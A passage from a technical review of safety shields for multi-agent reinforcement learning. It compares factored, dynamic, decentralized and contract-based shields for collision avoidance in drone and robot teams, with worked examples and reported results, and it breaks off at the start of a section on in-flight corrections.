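Because each shield covers only the next k steps, the software can compute it during the run, even in a space too large to compute shields for in advance. Xiao and colleagues tested this in an unbounded space where robots had momentum. "Stay" meant keeping the current velocity, so they added a "brake" action, which took longer to stop a faster robot. The table gives the average number of collisions in testing. The comparison policies had no shield and learned from penalties for unsafe behaviour.

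| Robots | Spreading out to targets, penalties only | Reaching a target despite adversaries, penalties only | Either task, dynamic shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 0 |
| 12 | 38.2 | 43.5 | 0 |

These shields used the correct equations of motion. In another test, Xiao and colleagues removed the brake and trained a neural network on 300,000 simulated runs to model the motion. The reported safety rate stayed above 90% with four and eight robots. That is better than the policies without shields, but far from a guarantee. Even a 99% rate would mean a collision in about one of every 100 steps. The test doesn't show how much of the problem came from the learned model and how much from the missing brake.

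The objection about crowding is more serious for dynamic shields than for factored ones. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that if all the robots gather, their shields merge into a central shield. The software has to compute this shield in flight, when the robots are closest together. The paper doesn't analyse how the computation time grows.

### Why a short look-ahead can fail

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* also argues that looking only k steps ahead doesn't guarantee lasting safety. In the first corridor, for example, a shield that looked only one step ahead would let the drone hold its speed at (cell 3, speed 2), leaving it too little room to stop.

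A larger k doesn't necessarily help, because the algorithm of Xiao and colleagues can keep a shield until it expires. A 10-step shield looks 10 steps ahead when it is new, but only one step ahead just before the software replaces it. Their proof shows that the robots stay safe while a shield is in force, but not that the next shield will start from a state in which a safe action exists, so the objection is correct.

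The gap is harmless on a grid where robots can stop instantly, because any collision-free state stays safe if every robot waits. For robots with momentum, one fix is to require every look-ahead to end with all the robots stopped, clear of each other and able to stay there. If the software can't find a better manoeuvre later, the robots can finish the old one and wait.

Shields also have to merge while the robots still have room to stop. Suppose two drones fly straight at each other at 6 m/s, make a decision every half second, and share a shield only when they are within 10 metres. If they are 14 metres apart at one decision, their separate shields let both hold their speed. By the next decision they are 8 metres apart, but together they need 9 metres to stop. If each drone may accelerate to 8 m/s before the next decision, the shields have to merge at 23 metres, even ignoring the size of the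 drones. Xiao and colleagues suggest grouping robots by position but don't derive a safe distance.

### Sectors in urban air traffic

Air traffic control already divides airspace into sectors and hands aircraft from one controller to the next. *Decentralized Control Synthesis for Air Traffic Management in Urban Air Mobility* (Bharadwaj, Carr and colleagues, 2021) applies this arrangement to air taxis and cargo aircraft over a city. Each sector has a "vertihub" that controls entry and oversees several vertiports, where aircraft take off and land. Neighbouring sectors overlap in a hand-off region, where an aircraft that is refused entry loiters and repeats its request.

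The hubs are complete traffic controllers rather than shields for a learned policy. A 2019 forerunner did use one shield per sector, but to enforce a narrower set of rules, such as minimum separation. The newer design can also guarantee progress. Each hub must keep the number of aircraft in its sector below a limit and grant every request within a fixed number of steps. It also has a contract with each neighbour that limits how long either may keep the other's aircraft waiting. These limits must be compatible, because an aircraft loitering outside one sector takes up capacity in the neighbouring one. In simulations with hand-off regions close together, aircraft in one sector could not advance until the next sector had cleared.

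The controllers take a long time to compute, but that time doesn't depend on the number of aircraft in the fleet. A hub with three vertiports took 23 seconds, one with four took 21 minutes, and one with five took four hours. The simulation used demand data with 1,000 vertiports, which would need 200 hubs of five. Once the engineers have chosen the contracts by hand, computers can work on all the hubs in parallel.

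In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, a hub tracks how many aircraft are in its sector and how long they have waited, but not exactly where they are. The limit on numbers prevents overcrowding, but preventing collisions between aircraft in the same sector requires another layer of control.

### Corridors without a controller

Aloor and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors*, trained simulated fixed-wing aircraft to organise themselves without a sector controller in a single corridor, two consecutive corridors, or a corridor that splits. No aircraft collided, but with ten aircraft and a split corridor, they were less than the required 300 metres apart about 17% of the time. With lighter traffic, this happened less than 8% of the time.

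In a later study, Aloor, Govada and Balakrishnan trained a policy with five aircraft in a single corridor, then used it without retraining in a network of 18 corridors with up to 40 aircraft. Each aircraft observes its neighbours' relative positions and motion, but the aircraft don't exchange plans. In the full network, each aircraft spent 3.3% to 4.2% of its time too close to another aircraft, or about five seconds of a two-minute flight. In a smaller network with two successive merges, the proportion reached 5.8%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the required separation was only 150 metres.

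The aircraft learned to slow down or take longer paths in the gaps between corridors, where they had more room. The gaps thus worked much like hand-off regions, but nothing enforced the waiting, because the policy learned separation only from rewards and penalties. The simulation also had no wind or communication failures. Aloor and colleagues therefore propose adding a separate safety filter. Low, Aloor and colleagues (2026), in *Time-To-Reach Separation and Safety Filtering*, tested one for aircraft merging into a corridor. It gives priority to the aircraft that can arrive soonest and changes the planned commands as little as possible. In a crowded simulated merge, this filter was safer and more efficient than one that ignored priority.

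### What each design needs

The table covers the designs in which a shield or controller enforces the rules.

| | Factored shields | Dynamic shields | Sector hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must each robot see? | Its own state; the shield needs the states of all robots in its region and those asking to enter | Its own state; the software needs all positions to form groups, and each shield needs its group's full state | Its own position and route; the hub needs aircraft counts, waiting times and free landing slots |
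| Who communicates, and when? | Robots with their shield at every step; two shields at each border crossing | All robots with the grouping software, and each group with its shield, at every step | Aircraft with the hub on arrival and while waiting; hubs with their neighbours and vertiports |
| Who must obey? | Every robot in the region or asking to enter, including after a refusal | Every robot in the group | Every aircraft in the sector or waiting to enter; neighbouring hubs must keep their contracts |
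| How does the cost grow? | Exponentially with the limit per region; with a fixed limit, in proportion to the number of regions | Exponentially with the largest group, during flight | Steeply with the number of vertiports per hub, but not with total fleet size |

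## Deriving a separate shield for each robot from a central one

Factored and dynamic shields still exchange messages at every step, and radio links can fail. Decentralized shielding avoids the need for messages by giving each robot its own shield, which uses only the information available to that robot. Melcer (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments*, argues that even a team with a working link needs a safe backup in case of hardware failure or radio interference.

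One way to build a separate shield for each robot is to compute a central shield first and then split it. If no central shield exists for a rule, no decentralized one exists either, so the first step also identifies rules that cannot be enforced even centrally. In 2022, Melcer and colleagues published a method for splitting the shield when all the robots observe the same safety-relevant facts.

### What makes a shield separable

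The separate shields need two properties. First, every combination of individually permitted actions must be safe. Melcer and colleagues call a shield with this property Cartesian, because its safe joint actions are the Cartesian product (all the combinations) of one list of actions per robot. A central shield often lacks this property. If blue is in cell 2 of the corridor and orange is in cell 4, either robot may enter cell 3, but not both.

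The second property is that each robot can work out the shield's next state without knowing what the others did. Melcer and colleagues call this unambiguous. Their counterexample has several robots that each control a water valve and can see only whether water is flowing. If no water comes out of a valve, the valve may be closed, or it may be open with nothing flowing by chance. The shield can be in a different state in each case, so the other robots don't know which actions are safe next.

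Collision shields often have the second property already. If all the robots see the same positions and each set of positions belongs to only one shield state, every robot can identify the state from the positions.

### Splitting a table of joint actions

With blue in cell 2 and orange in cell 4, the central shield permits eight of the nine joint actions:

| | Orange left | Orange stays | Orange right |
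|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue left** | safe | safe | safe |
| **Blue stays** | safe | safe | safe |
| **Blue right** | unsafe | safe | safe |

The algorithm starts with any one safe joint action, then tries to add further actions for each robot in turn. It accepts an action only if every new combination is safe. Written as (blue, orange), the steps might be:

1. Start with (stay, stay).
2. Try "left" for blue. This adds (left, stay), which is safe, so blue may move left.
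3. Try "right" for blue. This adds (right, stay), which is also safe, so blue may move right.
4. Try "left" for orange. This adds one combination for each of blue's three actions, including (right, left), which is unsafe. Orange may not move left.
5. Try "right" for orange. All three new combinations are safe, so orange may move right.

Blue can now take any action, and orange has to keep out of cell 3. Blue has right of way only because the algorithm tried blue's actions first. If it had tried orange's first, orange would get the empty cell. Melcer compares this to drivers at a stop sign, who don't need to talk because they all know in advance who goes first.

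Even with right of way, blue can't force orange into a position where it has no safe action. If blue is in cell 5 and orange is against the wall in cell 6, orange can't make room, so every joint action in which blue moves right is unsafe, and the algorithm blocks "right" for blue whatever the order.

The starting action matters too. With blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 4, the central shield permits six joint actions, and the algorithm can split them in several ways:

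| Starting action | Tried first | Blue may | Orange may | Joint actions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (stay, stay) | either | move left, stay | stay, move right | 4 |
| (left, right) | blue | do anything | move right | 3 |
| (left, right) | orange | move left | do anything | 3 |

In each row, adding any other action would allow an unsafe combination, but the first row leaves the team more options than the others. The algorithm makes both choices arbitrarily. Melcer and colleagues suggest randomizing the order, which would spread the right of way among the robots. Every split here also rules out some safe coordinated moves.

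The algorithm also lists which shield state follows each possible observation. To keep the shield unambiguous, it rejects any action, even a safe one, that would assign two different states to the same observation.

Melcer and colleagues prove that the resulting shields together enforce the central shield's rule, assuming that every action is available in every state. If the central shield already has both properties, the separate shields allow every joint action that it allows. Otherwise, they still allow at least one joint action in every state. An engineer could guarantee that much by fixing a single safe joint action for each state, but this would leave the policies no choice of action.

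### How much freedom remains

Melcer and colleagues tested the method on the two-robot collision shields described earlier, which have 25 joint actions.

| | Robots on a grid | Robots with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Central shield states before reduction | 71,130 | 170,348 |
| Joint actions permitted by the central shield, on average | 23.30 | 21.67 |
| Joint actions permitted by the separate shields, on average | 22.07 | 20.81 |

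Splitting the grid shield took under 30 seconds. The separate shields kept about 95% of the permitted joint actions on the grid and 96% with momentum, and policies trained under them earned similar rewards overall.

These figures are averages over shield states, so they don't show how much freedom robots lose when they meet. For two robots side by side on an open grid, 22 of the 25 joint actions are safe, but separate lists can keep at most 16 of them. Robots far apart lose nothing. A team that spreads out over a large site would therefore lose very little from the split, while one that queues at a depot could lose much more than 5%.

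### When the robots see different things

Drones often have different views. One may see a teammate whose camera points elsewhere. A drone's observation may then fit several states, and its shield has to choose actions that are safe in all of them.

For a single robot, the shield can list the states that fit the robot's observations and permit only the actions that are safe in all of them. With two robots, this reasoning can become circular. In Melcer's four-state example, when the state is A, robot 1 can't rule out C and robot 2 can't rule out B. Robot 1 knows that the state isn't B, but robot 2 doesn't, so robot 2's choice depends on what robot 1 would do in B. Robot 1 therefore has to consider what it would do in B, and it may also have to consider other states that it couldn't rule out if the state were B.

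### Why no algorithm can settle every case

In 1990, Pnueli and Rosner proved that the general problem is undecidable for two controllers that receive different inputs and can't communicate, so no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible rule, whether suitable controllers exist. *Uniform Distributed Synthesis*, by Finkbeiner and Schewe, gives a newer proof, which turns the question into whether a computer program ever halts.

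In their proof, each controller receives a start signal that the other can't see, then must output successive snapshots of the program's run. The rule compares the two outputs when they overlap. If one controller outputs a snapshot while the other outputs the snapshot that follows it, their next two snapshots must be related in the same way. Neither controller knows when the other started, so neither can tell which snapshots the rule is comparing. They can satisfy the rule every time only by outputting the program's true run. A final clause requires the program to finish, so suitable controllers exist exactly when the program halts, which no algorithm can decide for every program.

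The difficulty arises when each controller knows something that the other doesn't. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (2026) describes this as incomparable information that the processes can't reconcile. If the controllers can be ranked so that each knows everything the next one knows, Finkbeiner and Schewe's algorithm always gives an answer, but its running time is a tower of exponentials that grows with the number of ranks.

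This proof doesn't apply directly to shields, because its requirement that the program must finish is not a safety specification. Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Synthesis for LTL Fragments*, studied simple safety rules that look at most one step ahead. They found that the problem is decidable when the controllers have no inputs in common, but can become undecidable when a third controller receives the inputs of two others. Supervisors block actions much as shields do. According to *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015), an algorithm can decide whether local supervisors can enforce a safety rule, but not whether they can also ensure that the system always remains able to complete its task.

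An undecidable problem can still have solutions in particular cases. Finkbeiner and Schewe note that if controllers with finite memory exist, a program can find them by trying every candidate in turn. If none exist, the search may never end. A practical method has to limit the search in advance, so it may miss a solution.

### Letting a solver decide who adapts

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, limit the search to shields that read the current observation and, if necessary, a fixed number of earlier ones. Their simpler algorithm splits the central shield's table separately for each state, giving each robot a list of actions for that state. For each observation, it then permits a robot only the actions that are on its list for every state consistent with that observation. If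 those lists have no action in common, the algorithm fails.

Whether that happens can depend on which robot adapts to the other. In their example, two robots each have two actions, A and B. They must choose the same action in state 0 and opposite actions in state 1. Only robot 1 can tell the states apart.

| Who adapts | State 0 | State 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 2 | Robot 1: A, robot 2: A | Robot 1: A, robot 2: B | Fails, because robot 2 can't tell when to switch |
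| Robot 1 | Robot 1: A, robot 2: A | Robot 1: B, robot 2: A | Works |

The simpler algorithm processes one state at a time, so it may well pick the first option. Trying every combination of splits would avoid this mistake, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of states.

Melcer and colleagues therefore use a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, or proves that there are none. Some variables record which split applies in each state. Others record which actions each robot may take after each observation. The formula has three requirements:

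- Every state has a chosen split.
- If that split excludes an action for a robot, the robot may not take the action after any observation it could receive in that state.
- After every observation, each robot has at least one permitted action.

In the two-state example, letting robot 2 adapt would exclude B in state 0 and A in state 1. Robot 2 observes the same thing in both states, so it would have no action left. This violates the third requirement, so the solver has to choose another split.

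The extra search isn't always necessary. Both algorithms succeeded in one test where two robots on a grid could see each other only within two cells. Robots further apart can't collide in one step, so every action is safe in all the states they might confuse. Drones that need room to brake must see further. The two drones in the previous section that approached at 6 m/s and were free to accelerate would have to see each other from at least 23 metres away.

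Only the solver succeeded in a harder test in which the robots had to move at every step and normally saw only adjacent cells. Each robot had a flashlight that revealed the other robot within five cells for one step and then had to recharge. On a 6-by-6 grid, the solver found shields that used no past observations in under 0.1 seconds. Finding shields that used one past observation took 3 seconds, and these shields let the robots move more freely just after a light went out. With two past observations, the solver took 273 seconds because the formula had grown from about 15,000 variables to 26 million.

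Any shields the solver finds are safe as long as the model is correct, but a failure rules out only shields that split this central shield, with this abstraction and this much memory. In the test with momentum, for example, robots that saw only their relative position had no solution without memory. The solver succeeded once they could remember one earlier observation, which let them work out their velocity. A finer abstraction can also help, since merging all distances of two cells or more into one state may hide a solution. The solver can also fail because it requires a safe choice in states that more cautious shields might never let the robots enter. After a failure, an engineer can try more memory, finer cells or better sensors, but even repeated failures don't prove that no shield exists.

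### Shields that remember

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) gives each robot's shield a memory that isn't limited to a fixed number of observations. The engineer describes which sequences of team states are safe, and software turns the description into a central machine and then into a local machine for each robot. Each local machine tracks which states of the central machine are consistent with everything its robot has observed so far, and permits only actions that are allowed in all of those states.

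Memory can help even when the robots see nothing. In one example, two blind robots must reach their targets without ending up in the same cell. Their observations never change, so a shield that uses only the current observation can't guide them. With memory, each shield can count steps and follow its part of an agreed sequence of three safe positions.

The method can also run out of safe options. Yang and Yoshida call this a shield failure, and it means that the shield can't offer its robot any action that it can guarantee. They measured how often this happened on random 4-by-4 grids with nine obstacles, where the robots chose at random among their permitted actions. These are the results for their least restrictive shield:

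| Robots | Viewing radius | Runs with a shield failure | Runs in which all robots reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 92.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.2% | 53.3% |

No robots collided in any of these runs, whereas 97% of runs with three unshielded robots ended in a collision. Letting the three robots see one cell farther cut shield failures from 41% to 2%. A more cautious shield never failed, but it mostly kept the robots in place, and all three reached their targets in less than 1% of runs.

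The test conditions were severe, with obstacles filling more than half of each grid. But the test was too easy in one way, because it counted a collision only when two robots ended a step in the same cell. Two robots swapping cells head-on didn't count, although real drones would crash doing this. A real drone also needs a fallback for the remaining 2%, and hovering may not be safe if a teammate is about to enter the drone's cell.

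### Learning a shield without a model

All these methods need a model and a written rule. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) describes an attempt to do without either. During training, the robots receive a signal whenever a joint action breaks the unknown rule, and neural networks learn to predict these violations.

Each robot's network scores its actions from 0 to 1, and its shield permits those that score above 0.5. The networks are trained together through a joint score that is never lower than the lowest individual score. If training correctly pushes the joint score of an unsafe combination of actions close to 0, at least one robot's action in that combination must also have a low score, so that robot's shield blocks it. Each network divides its scores by the highest one, so its best action always scores 1 and the shield always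 permits at least one action.

This method gives up the guarantee of zero violations. The robots have to break the rule before the networks can learn it, and afterwards safety depends on how accurate the networks are. In simulated tests on a grid and in two kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked, violations fell to zero as training continued. The method also assumes that every robot sees the full state and that every state has a safe action. The second assumption fails for a drone that is too close to a wall to brake in time, so the method in its current form doesn't suit fast flight.

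### What the robots must see, send and obey

The 2022 method requires each robot to observe everything the central shield uses, such as the relative position of every teammate. The later methods allow robots to observe less, provided that each robot still has a safe action for every observation.

The robots don't exchange messages in flight, but they need to load shields from the same split before take-off. If blue's shield comes from a split that gives blue right of way and orange's comes from one that favours orange, both may enter the empty cell between them. The robots also have to keep their steps synchronized, because the model assumes they all act at once.

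Every robot must follow its own shield at every step. The blue robot's permitted actions are safe only if the orange robot also takes a permitted action, so a robot that violates its shield can endanger a teammate that follows its own.

The main computational burden remains when the shield is split, because the central shield grows exponentially with the number of robots. The 2022 algorithm takes time proportional to the number of combinations of shield state and observation. The solver's search adds more computation, and local machines with memory can grow exponentially with the number of central states. Melcer and colleagues tested only pairs of robots, and Yang and Yoshida tested at most three.

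The finished separate shields take up less memory than the central one because each robot stores only its own actions. For the three drones on the 10-by-10 map, the central shield took 11.4 GB, and each separate shield needs about 456 MB.

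## Giving each robot a duty that the others can rely on

When an algorithm splits a central shield, the order in which it tries the robots' actions determines which robot has right of way. Engineers can instead set the right of way themselves by giving each robot a duty that the other robots' shields can rely on. A set of these duties, one per robot, is called a contract.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the idea with two robots that each choose action 0 or action 1. Only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe, and the team earns most from (1,0). Suppose that each shield must allow for anything the other robot might do. Robot 1's shield then has to forbid action 1, because robot 2 might choose 1 as well, and robot 2's shield has to forbid it for the same reason. Only (0,0) remains, so the team loses its best joint action. One duty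 brings it back:

| Duty | Robot 1 may choose | Robot 2 may choose | Joint actions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | (0,0) |
| Robot 2 always chooses 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | (0,0) and (1,0) |
| Robot 1 always chooses 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | (0,0) and (0,1) |

Splitting a central shield would also give one of the last two rows, but possibly the wrong one.

Suppose two drones reach a gap with room for only one, and drone 1 should go first because it carries medicine. A practical duty for drone 2 is to stay out until drone 1 is through, written ¬enter₂ W through₁, because a duty to wait forever would strand it.

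### Relying only on robots earlier in an order

Assume-guarantee reasoning replaces one proof about a whole system with a smaller proof for each component. Computer scientists developed it in the 1970s and 1980s for programs that run side by side. The notation ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ means that component C guarantees G as long as A holds. The components in that early work were finished programs, but a learned policy doesn't exist yet when the engineer computes its shield, so the shield has to provide the guarantee.

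*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* puts the robots in an order and lets each one rely only on the duties of robots before it. If φᵢ is the duty of robot i, the proofs are

⟨true⟩ robot 1 ⟨φ₁⟩, ⟨φ₁⟩ robot 2 ⟨φ₂⟩, ⟨φ₁ ∧ φ₂⟩ robot 3 ⟨φ₃⟩, and so on.

The engineer chooses duties that together imply the team's safety specification. Each robot then gets a small model that contains only the variables it observes and excludes any behaviour that the earlier duties rule out. Solving the usual safety game on each model gives one local shield per robot. Together, these shields enforce the whole specification, provided they allow at least one joint action in every state.

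In a small model, the method counts an observation as safe only if every team state that fits it is safe. Suppose that two robots can each be in zone 0 or zone 1, that only (1,1) is unsafe, and that each robot observes only its own zone. A robot in zone 1 may be in a safe team state, such as (1,0), but if both shields treat zone 1 as safe, the robots can reach (1,1).

### Why a car needs a promise from the car behind

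The main test was a line of cars in which the front car drives at random and a learned policy controls each of the others. Every second, a car brakes, coasts or accelerates, changing its speed by at most 2 m/s. Speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s, so cars can reverse. The gap between neighbouring cars must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. Each following car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them.

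An obvious duty is for each car to keep the gap ahead of it within these limits. Without further assumptions, however, only the rearmost car can have a local shield for this duty. Any other car might be hit from behind, and in this model a collision stops both cars and leaves them uncontrollable. The next car ahead could then reverse into them. Letting each car observe the gap behind it doesn't help, because the car still can't prevent the one behind from hitting it.

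The solution is to start with the rearmost car. It has no car behind it, so its shield can guarantee the gap ahead without assumptions. The next car's shield may then assume that nothing will hit it from behind, and so on up the line.

For two controlled cars and gaps of up to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the local shield took 3 seconds. For gaps of up to the full 200 metres, the local shield took 6.5 seconds. Because all the controlled cars are alike, the same local shield was used for nine of them in a ten-car line. A longer line of identical cars would need no further synthesis.

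The second test was a simulated chemical plant with ten production units. Each unit observed only its own storage level and a clock, and opened or closed its three inflows every half second. No tank was allowed to overflow, and the two units that supplied consumers were not allowed to run empty. One of these two had two outflows, and its outside supplier could not keep up with both, so no local shield existed for it unless the units feeding it were also guaranteed not to run empty. Once every unit had the duty not to run empty, two types of local shield covered the whole plant. They took less than a second to compute, while computing a central shield was infeasible.

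The engineers chose all these duties by hand. The method checks a choice of duties but doesn't suggest one.

### Training one robot at a time

The same duties can simplify training. In the line of cars, a car affects the car behind it by changing speed. It could affect the car ahead only by hitting it, which its shield prevents. Each car's experience therefore depends only on the cars in front of it.

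Cascading learning uses this to train the policies one after another. It first trains a robot whose observations don't depend on any other learned policy, fixes that robot's policy, and moves on to a robot that depends only on policies already fixed. Robots that haven't been trained yet can act at random, because they can't affect the one in training. It trains the cars from front to back, although their shields rely on one another from back to front.

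Each policy therefore trains under the conditions it will meet in use. The method stops with an error if two robots depend on each other. It optimises each robot's own cost, so the team's total cost may not be the lowest possible. If each training run finds a unique best policy, the result is Pareto optimal, meaning that no robot can do better without another doing worse.

In the ten-car line, the score was the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds, so lower was better. Cascading learning reduced it to 26,435, an average gap of about 29 metres. Under the same shields, a single policy that chose the joint action for all nine cars barely improved on random driving, which scored 71,871. MAPPO, a widely used algorithm for training teams, reached 16,854 in its best run without a shield, but the cars in that run drove very close together and risked crashing. Many other MAPPO runs scored above 100,000,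 mainly because of penalties for safety violations.

In the chemical plant, the lowest costs were 172 for cascading learning, 292 for the single policy and 291 for MAPPO. This comparison is more favourable to cascading learning, which achieved a lower cost than MAPPO and kept the shields' safety guarantee.

### Mutual duties without a circular proof

Shields can become more cautious when each robot can rely only on robots earlier in the order. Suppose a line of drones is flying at 6 m/s, and each drone can brake at 4 m/s² and makes a decision every half second. The rear drone comes first in the order, so its shield can't assume that the drone ahead will avoid a crash. If a crash could stop that drone instantly, the rear drone must treat it like the boundary in the earlier braking example, and needs a gap of 7.5 metres (4.5 of them for braking) to keep its speed for another half second.

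If the rear drone could rely on the one ahead never to crash, a gap of 3 metres would be enough, because the drone ahead would also need at least 4.5 metres to stop. Both figures ignore the drones' size and any position error. But the drone ahead can keep that duty only if the rear drone doesn't hit it. Each drone's duty then depends on the other's, so neither can be established first.

This kind of circular reasoning can fail. If each drone's proof shows only that it will keep its duty as long as the other does, both drones can break their duties in the same step without contradicting either proof.

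*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* avoids the problem by checking all the duties at once. It translates each duty into a safety automaton and combines these automata with the model of the whole team. Let W₀ be the set of all states in this product. Then repeat:

Wₖ₊₁ is the set of all states in which no duty is broken and each robot has a non-empty list of actions such that choosing any one action from each list always leads to a state in Wₖ.

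The process stops when a pass removes no states. The contract is certified if its duties together imply the team's safety specification and the starting state has not been removed. In each remaining state, the software chooses one set of lists that meets the condition, preferring longer lists, and gives each robot its own list as an action mask.

The proof is by induction over time steps. The team starts in a remaining state, and every combination of permitted actions leads to another remaining state, so no duty is ever broken. In the line of drones, neither drone's duty has to be established before the other's, because the masks prevent either drone from breaking its duty in the next step.

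This certification still requires the computation that a central shield needs. A list may contain a single action, so the calculation retains a state exactly when some joint action keeps the team among the remaining states. A central safety game for the duties uses the same test, and the software repeats the whole calculation for every contract it checks.

### Choosing a contract during training

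Several contracts may be safe but lead to different rewards. A stricter contract with shorter action lists can be better than a looser one, because settling which robot does what can make the task easier to learn. The method therefore builds a library of certified contracts before training and tries them out during training.

The policies train under one contract for a block of 5 or 10 episodes, and the software records the average team reward. It tries each contract once, then picks the one with the highest score

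S/N + β√(log(1 + T)/N).

N counts the blocks trained under that contract, S is the sum of their rewards, and T is the larger of 1 and the total count for all contracts. Older blocks count for less because the policies keep changing. The second term favours contracts with few recent trials, and β sets its strength. Contracts change only between episodes, so each episode runs under a single certified contract.

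The paper tests the method in six simulated environments. The last column of the table shows whether local shields exist that account for any action teammates might take. The paper calls these "factorised" shields, but they differ from the factored shields that divide space into regions.

| Environment | Agents | Contracts considered | Contracts certified | Shields without duties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
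| Car Platoon: keep safe gaps | 2 | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Flatland: trains avoid deadlock | 2 | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Level-Based Foraging: lift food together | 2 | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Connector: keep reserved routes clear | 2 | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| RWARE: make way for a loaded warehouse robot | 2 | 1,369 | 16 | No |
| Pressure Plate: hold doors open for a runner | 3 | 2 | 1 | No |

Pressure Plate shows most clearly why a duty can be necessary. Two robots stand on plates that keep two doors open, while a third, the runner, passes through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. If the other two might step off their plates at any moment, the runner can't safely enter either door. The certified contract obliges each of the other two to stay on its plate until the runner reaches the goal, and obliges the runner to keep its way back open.

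In the three environments where ordinary shields (those without duties) exist, policies trained with contracts earned more reward than policies trained with ordinary shields. Their reward approached that of a shielded central policy that chose actions for the whole team. Training with contracts took between half an hour and just over an hour on average, about as long as training with ordinary shields. These times exclude building the library, for which the paper gives no separate figure.

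The evidence for the search itself is weaker than the number of contracts suggests. Pressure Plate had only one certified contract, so there was nothing to choose between. In each of the other five environments, at most two certified contracts were stricter than the original specification. The duties were short formulas over labels that the researchers had defined for each task, and some of these labels already described good teamwork, such as giving way in a queue. In Level-Based Foraging, the researchers set β to 0 to stop the software from returning to safe contracts that earned little reward.

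The comparison also left out shields made by splitting a central shield. These can keep coordinated actions such as (1,0), so they might have worked in the three environments where no shields without duties exist.

Larger teams would make the search much harder. With ten candidate duties per robot, two robots have 100 possible contracts and five have 100,000. Each check also covers a larger model of the team.

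### When a robot breaks its duty

Neither proof covers a robot that breaks its duty. In the first example, robot 1's shield permits action 1 because robot 2's duty is to choose 0. If robot 2 chooses 1, the team ends up in (1,1) even though robot 1's shield worked as designed. A robot can also break its duty while obeying its shield, for example if a teammate sends it a false position.

The line of drones shows the risk of relying on others. If a drone stops dead, a follower 3 metres behind will hit it, because the follower needs 4.5 metres to stop even if it brakes at once. The drones behind may then crash too. With a gap of 7.5 metres, the follower could stop in time.

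A monitor can detect a broken duty, but the robots still need a safe response. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks a shield's assumptions about its surroundings at every step. When an assumption fails, the system pauses the learned policy, weakens the assumption to fit what happened and computes a new shield. If no shield exists under the weaker assumption, the system also weakens the safety specification or goals. The tests used a simulated mine pump and a video game, each with a single agent. A drone would need a safe way to wait during the repair, and the broken duty might already have put it in a losing state.

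A more practical option for drones is to agree in advance on what a faulty one must do. In *Safe Platooning of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles via Reachability*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2015) designed controllers for quadrotors flying in single file. They assume a faulty quadrotor will leave the line's altitude range within 1.5 seconds. Until then, the others treat it as an opponent that might make any move. In a simulation with five quadrotors, the middle one reversed. The fourth swerved around it, the fifth followed, and both rejoined the line, while the first two flew on undisturbed.

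The guarantee covers one such conflict per quadrotor, and more simultaneous conflicts require additional altitude ranges. Each quadrotor in the line normally checks only its neighbours in front and behind. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2016) note in a longer version of the work, *Reachability-Based Safety and Goal Satisfaction of Unmanned Aerial Platoons on Air Highways*, that a drone outside a line has to check every other drone. The weak point is the assumption that a faulty drone can still descend, since the fault may prevent it.

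Robots can also keep some margin in case a neighbour fails to do its part. In *Resilience to Non-Compliance in Coupled Cooperating Systems*, Butler and Paré (2024) consider agents that negotiate how much each must do for its neighbours' safety. Butler and Paré measure how far each neighbour falls short and calculate an upper bound on the total shortfall an agent can tolerate. One neighbour's extra effort can make up for another's failure. The method was tested on an epidemic model, so its value for drones is still unproven.

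If a robot drops out, another may be able to take over its duty. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) attaches each contract to a part of the task instead of a particular robot, so a replacement that meets the contract can step in without changes to the other policies. However, these contracts don't replace a collision shield, because they specify a time limit and a probability of success, and robots could share a cell in one of the test environments. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) likewise combines the robots' individual probabilities into a lower bound for the whole team.

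### What the robots must see, send and obey

| | Ordered duties | Mutual contract |
|---|---|---|
| What must each robot see? | Enough to judge its own duty; in the line of cars, its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap | Enough to work out its current action mask, which may depend on the state of the whole team |
| Who communicates, and when? | Nobody in operation; engineers fix the duties beforehand | Nobody in operation; during training, the robots agree on a contract between episodes |
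| Who must obey the shield? | Every robot, since each duty is part of the team's safety specification and later shields may rely on it | Every robot, since any shield may rely on any duty |
| How does the cost grow? | In proportion to the number of different robot types, if each local model stays the same size | Exponentially with the number of robots, for each contract checked |

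## Corrections computed in flight for fast quadrotors and large teams

Except for dynamic shields, the team designs described so far do their heavy computation before take-off, which limits team size and the detail of the drone model. Computing corrections during flight eases both limits because the software only has to handle the robots' current situation.

### New paths for robots on a collision course

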